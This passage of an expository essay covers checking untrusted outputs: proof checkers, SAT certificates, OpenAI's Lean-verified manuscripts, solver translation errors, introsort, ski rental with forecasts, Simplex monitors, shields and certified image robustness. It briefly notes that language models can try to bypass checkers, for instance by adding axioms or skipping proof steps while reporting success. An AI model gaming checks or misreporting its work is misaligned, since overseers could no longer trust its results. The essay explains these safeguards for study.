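A checker that uses the current map also catches outdated answers. If the street B–D closes, it rejects the route A–B–D. After the street reopens, it rejects a proof made during the closure that A–C–D was the shortest route, because that proof depends on B being at least 2 from D, and that distance is now only 1.

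Satisfiability solvers work in a similar way. If a problem has a solution, the solver prints the values and anyone can check them quickly. If it has none, the solver can record a proof that a separate program can check. These proofs can be very large: in 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek produced one of about 200 terabytes for a problem about Pythagorean triples.

A checker guarantees only the answers it accepts. If the heuristic never proposes a good one, the user needs another method. The checker also has to be strict, particularly when the heuristic makes many attempts. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is right. With a perfect checker, it takes about 100 attempts on average to get an accepted answer, but that answer is right. If the checker is instead a set of tests that passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, then out of 10,000 proposals it accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong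 ones.

Language models can also try to bypass a checker, so Pereira and colleagues ignored the model's reports of success. They rebuilt everything it had written and rejected any proof that added an axiom or used a command to skip a step.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* in The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs, but not all, have versions in Lean that a computer has checked. OpenAI says some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

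Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. It also reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of the model's success rate. They belong to 372 families of related results, and OpenAI published only what it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

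A Lean proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript, since a faulty definition can make a deep theorem trivial. IronFleet's specification had a similar gap, leaving out a property that users might expect. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. Still, reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than refereeing a long proof.

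### Language models that call solvers

A language model can translate a request in ordinary English into a formal problem and pass it to a solver. The solver's guarantee covers the formal problem, but the translation may be wrong.

Suppose a user asks for the shortest route from A to D and mentions that the road B–D is closed until nine. If the model leaves out the closure when it gives the map to the solver, the solver returns A–B–D with a valid certificate, and the user arrives at a closed road. Checking the solver's work cannot reveal the mistake, because A–B–D is the shortest route on the map the solver received.

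Simple checks on the formal problem catch some bad translations. A program can reject a file that puts a robot on a tile listed as empty, because the file contradicts itself. But a map that is missing a closure is still consistent, so only a comparison with the user's request would reveal the error. A second translation by the same model may help, but it could repeat the error, just as Ariane 5's backup computer failed for the same reason as the main one.

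Having the model translate the general rules once is safer, because people can review the translation before anyone relies on it. A delivery company, for instance, has the same actions available every day, and ordinary software can fill in each day's packages and addresses. Having the model write a new formal problem for each request is more flexible, but each translation needs its own review.

### Falling back on a safer method

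A sorting program can limit quicksort, a fast but unreliable method, by falling back on heapsort, which has a guaranteed limit. Quicksort picks an item from a list, puts smaller items on one side of it and larger items on the other, and then does the same to each side. It is usually very fast, but if it keeps picking items close to the smallest or largest, it needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons for $n$ items. Heapsort is usually slower but never needs more than about $2n\log_2 n$ comparisons.

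Introsort, which David Musser published in 1997, starts with quicksort and counts the successive splits that produced each part of the list. If the count for a part exceeds about $2\log_2 n$, it finishes that part with heapsort. For a million items, the limit is about 40 levels of splitting, with at most a million comparisons per level. Introsort therefore makes at most about 40 million comparisons before it switches, and heapsort needs at most about 40 million more. Quicksort alone could need 500 billion. On ordinary lists, the only extra work is keeping count.

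This works well because an unfinished quicksort does no harm, and heapsort can take over. A fallback is harder to design when the first method spends money that nobody can get back.

The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. With hindsight, the best cost is the number of days or 100, whichever is smaller. A skier who rents for 99 days and buys on day 100 pays the best cost if the season ends before day 100, and otherwise pays 199, just under twice the best cost. No fixed rule can guarantee a constant ratio below 2 between the skier's cost and the best cost across all purchase prices.

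A forecast of the season's length can help, but following it blindly is risky. A skier who expects a short season and always rents could pay any multiple of 100 if the season turns out to be long. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina limit this risk with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper. The skier buys on day $100\lambda$ if the forecast is for at least 100 days, and on day $100/\lambda$ otherwise.

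With $\lambda$ at 0.5, these are days 50 and 200. If the skier correctly expects a long season, the cost is 49 days of rent plus 100, or 149, when the lowest possible cost is 100. If the skier correctly expects a short one, renting throughout is optimal. A wrong forecast raises the cost most when the season ends on day 50 after a long forecast (149 instead of 50) or lasts at least 200 days after a short forecast (299 instead of 100). The cost is therefore at most 1.5 times the lowest possible when the forecast is right, and at most about 3 times the lowest possible whether or not it is right.

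In general, these two limits are $1+\lambda$ and $1+1/\lambda$. For a price of 100, the largest possible ratios are:

| $\lambda$ | Buy after a long forecast | Buy after a short forecast | Forecast right | Any forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 100 | day 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | day 50 | day 200 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| 0.2 | day 20 | day 500 | 1.19 | 5.99 |
| 0.1 | day 10 | day 1,000 | 1.09 | 10.99 |

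The forecast only has to be right about whether the season will last more than 100 days, and a small error that puts it on the wrong side costs the skier little. If the skier expects 90 days and the season lasts 110, renting throughout costs 110, while buying at the start would have cost 100.

The guarantee holds however bad the forecasts are, but choosing $\lambda$ well requires some idea of their quality. Judged by the worst cases alone, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 has a lower average ratio than ignoring the forecast if the forecast is right more than two thirds of the time. For a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the forecast must be right more than about 91% of the time. A skier who chose 0.1 because of last year's accuracy could do badly if the forecasts got worse, although the ratio would never exceed 11.

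Wei and Zhang proved in 2020 that no fixed rule can improve one of these limits without worsening the other, according to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025). Choosing the purchase day at random does better on average, as long as the length of the season doesn't depend on the choice. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and a price of 100, the limits on the expected ratio are about 1.27 and 2.61. The 2018 paper gave 2.58 for the second limit, which Kumar and colleagues corrected.

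*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) extends this to forecasts that give a probability for each possible length of season, and proves that they involve a similar trade-off. If the purchase price is $b$, a method that loses only about $\sqrt{b}$ when the forecast is perfect must risk a loss of at least the order of $b\log b$ when the forecast is wrong.

### Overruling a controller

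Unlike a ski renter, who can wait 50 days to see whether a forecast was right, a car may have to react within a second. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. (It is unrelated to the simplex method for linear programs.) The complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

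For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second squared needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 8} = 25 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the monitor checks twice a second, the car covers another 10 metres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking when an obstacle is less than 35 metres ahead. As long as the neural network doesn't speed up, the car then always stops in time, however badly the network drives.

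This assumes that the monitor uses the correct braking force. If a wet road halves that force, the car needs 50 metres to stop. Even if it starts braking 35 metres from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second. A monitor set for wet roads would start braking at 60 metres, but it would do so on dry days too and interrupt the network much more often.

The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it relies on the same perception software as the learned driver, neither will detect a closed lane that the software misses. Stopping prevents collisions, but it isn't always safe. The robotaxis that stopped during the San Francisco blackout blocked firefighters.

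A shield checks individual actions instead of handing over control. Its designers start with a model of the environment and mark every state in which harm has occurred. They then mark any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this step until they find no new states to mark. While the system runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

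Suppose a delivery robot in the four-junction town uses one unit of charge per unit of distance and can recharge only at A. The shield allows a move only if the robot will still have enough charge to get home. A robot that leaves A with 4 units can go through B to D, where it has 2 units left, exactly enough to return. If B–D closes while the robot is at D, the way home through C has length 3 and the robot is stranded. The shield allowed the trip, as designed, because its model did not include the closure.

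The designers could allow for one closure at any point in the trip. The robot would then need 4 units left when it reached D, in case the street from C to A closed when it was at C on the way home. It would have to start with 6 units instead of 4, so a robot with a 4-unit battery could never visit D.

Larger models can also make a shield impractical to compute. An environment with 30 features that can each be on or off has more than a billion states. A shield that prevents harm also does not guarantee progress, so a poor controller may keep choosing blocked actions and never reach its destination.

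### Certified robustness for images

Some guarantees apply to a neural network's answers even though nobody knows exactly how the network works. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) works with any image classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, uses the classifier to label each copy, and returns the most common label.

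The noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the picture smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.99 and $p_B$ is 0.01, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is 1.16.

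The proof relies on overlap. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and a small change to the picture shifts the cloud slightly. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the share of copies with a given label can't change much. With two labels, the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. A shift of size $d$ then lowers the share from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

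which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This is the same radius, because $p_B$ is $1-p_A$ when there are only two labels.

Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in those values. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift each of a thousand pixels by 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

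The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that it is correct. Even that guarantee holds only with high probability, because the method estimates $p_A$ from a sample. If all 2,000 noisy copies receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.9966. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, this limits the certified radius to about 1.35.

The noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues' classifier got 67% of the answers right with $\sigma$ at 0.25 and 57% with $\sigma$ at 0.5. With the stronger noise, 37% of the answers were both right and certified against changes up to size 1.

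Smoothing still takes a lot of computation, usually about 2,000 runs of the network per picture according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). The paper proposes a quicker test, such as whether the network's confidence is above a threshold, and uses a sample of ordinary pictures to set the threshold. In an experiment with changes up to size 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of pictures, while the quicker test approved 56% with 51 runs per picture. A version that uses full smoothing whenever the quicker test rejects a picture approved 72% with 829 runs per picture.

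The faster test has a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future pictures will pass it with an altered answer. This limit holds even under the worst small change to each picture, but only if the original pictures come from the same distribution as the sample. An attacker who can also choose the original picture can look for one of the exceptions, and the limit may not hold for new kinds of pictures.

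Other researchers build networks that can't react strongly to small changes. If a network's output can change by at most $K$ times the size of a change to its input, and its top answer leads by a margin $m$, then no change smaller than $m/K$ can reverse that lead. Certifying an answer this way takes one run of the network and no random sampling. These networks used to do badly on ImageNet, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. For changes up to size 1, it raised the share of answers that were both right and certified from 14.2% to 22.4%. This is still well below the 37% that smoothing achieved in 2019, but the certificates have no sampling error. For changes up to size 0.14, the share was 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for BRONet, a 2025 model trained with extra images.

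None of these certificates would help a driver with a closed road, because they don't cover how the network will respond to a change as large as a barrier across the street. The barrier might alter 10,000 pixels by 100 brightness levels each, a change of size 39, which is over thirty times the certified radius of 1.16.

A distant road-closed sign may change the image by less than the certified radius, in which case the guarantee is harmful. A sign that alters 100 pixels by 25 levels is a change of size about 1. If the network is certified to give the same output despite that change, and it outputs "open" without the sign, it is certain to output "open" with the sign there too.
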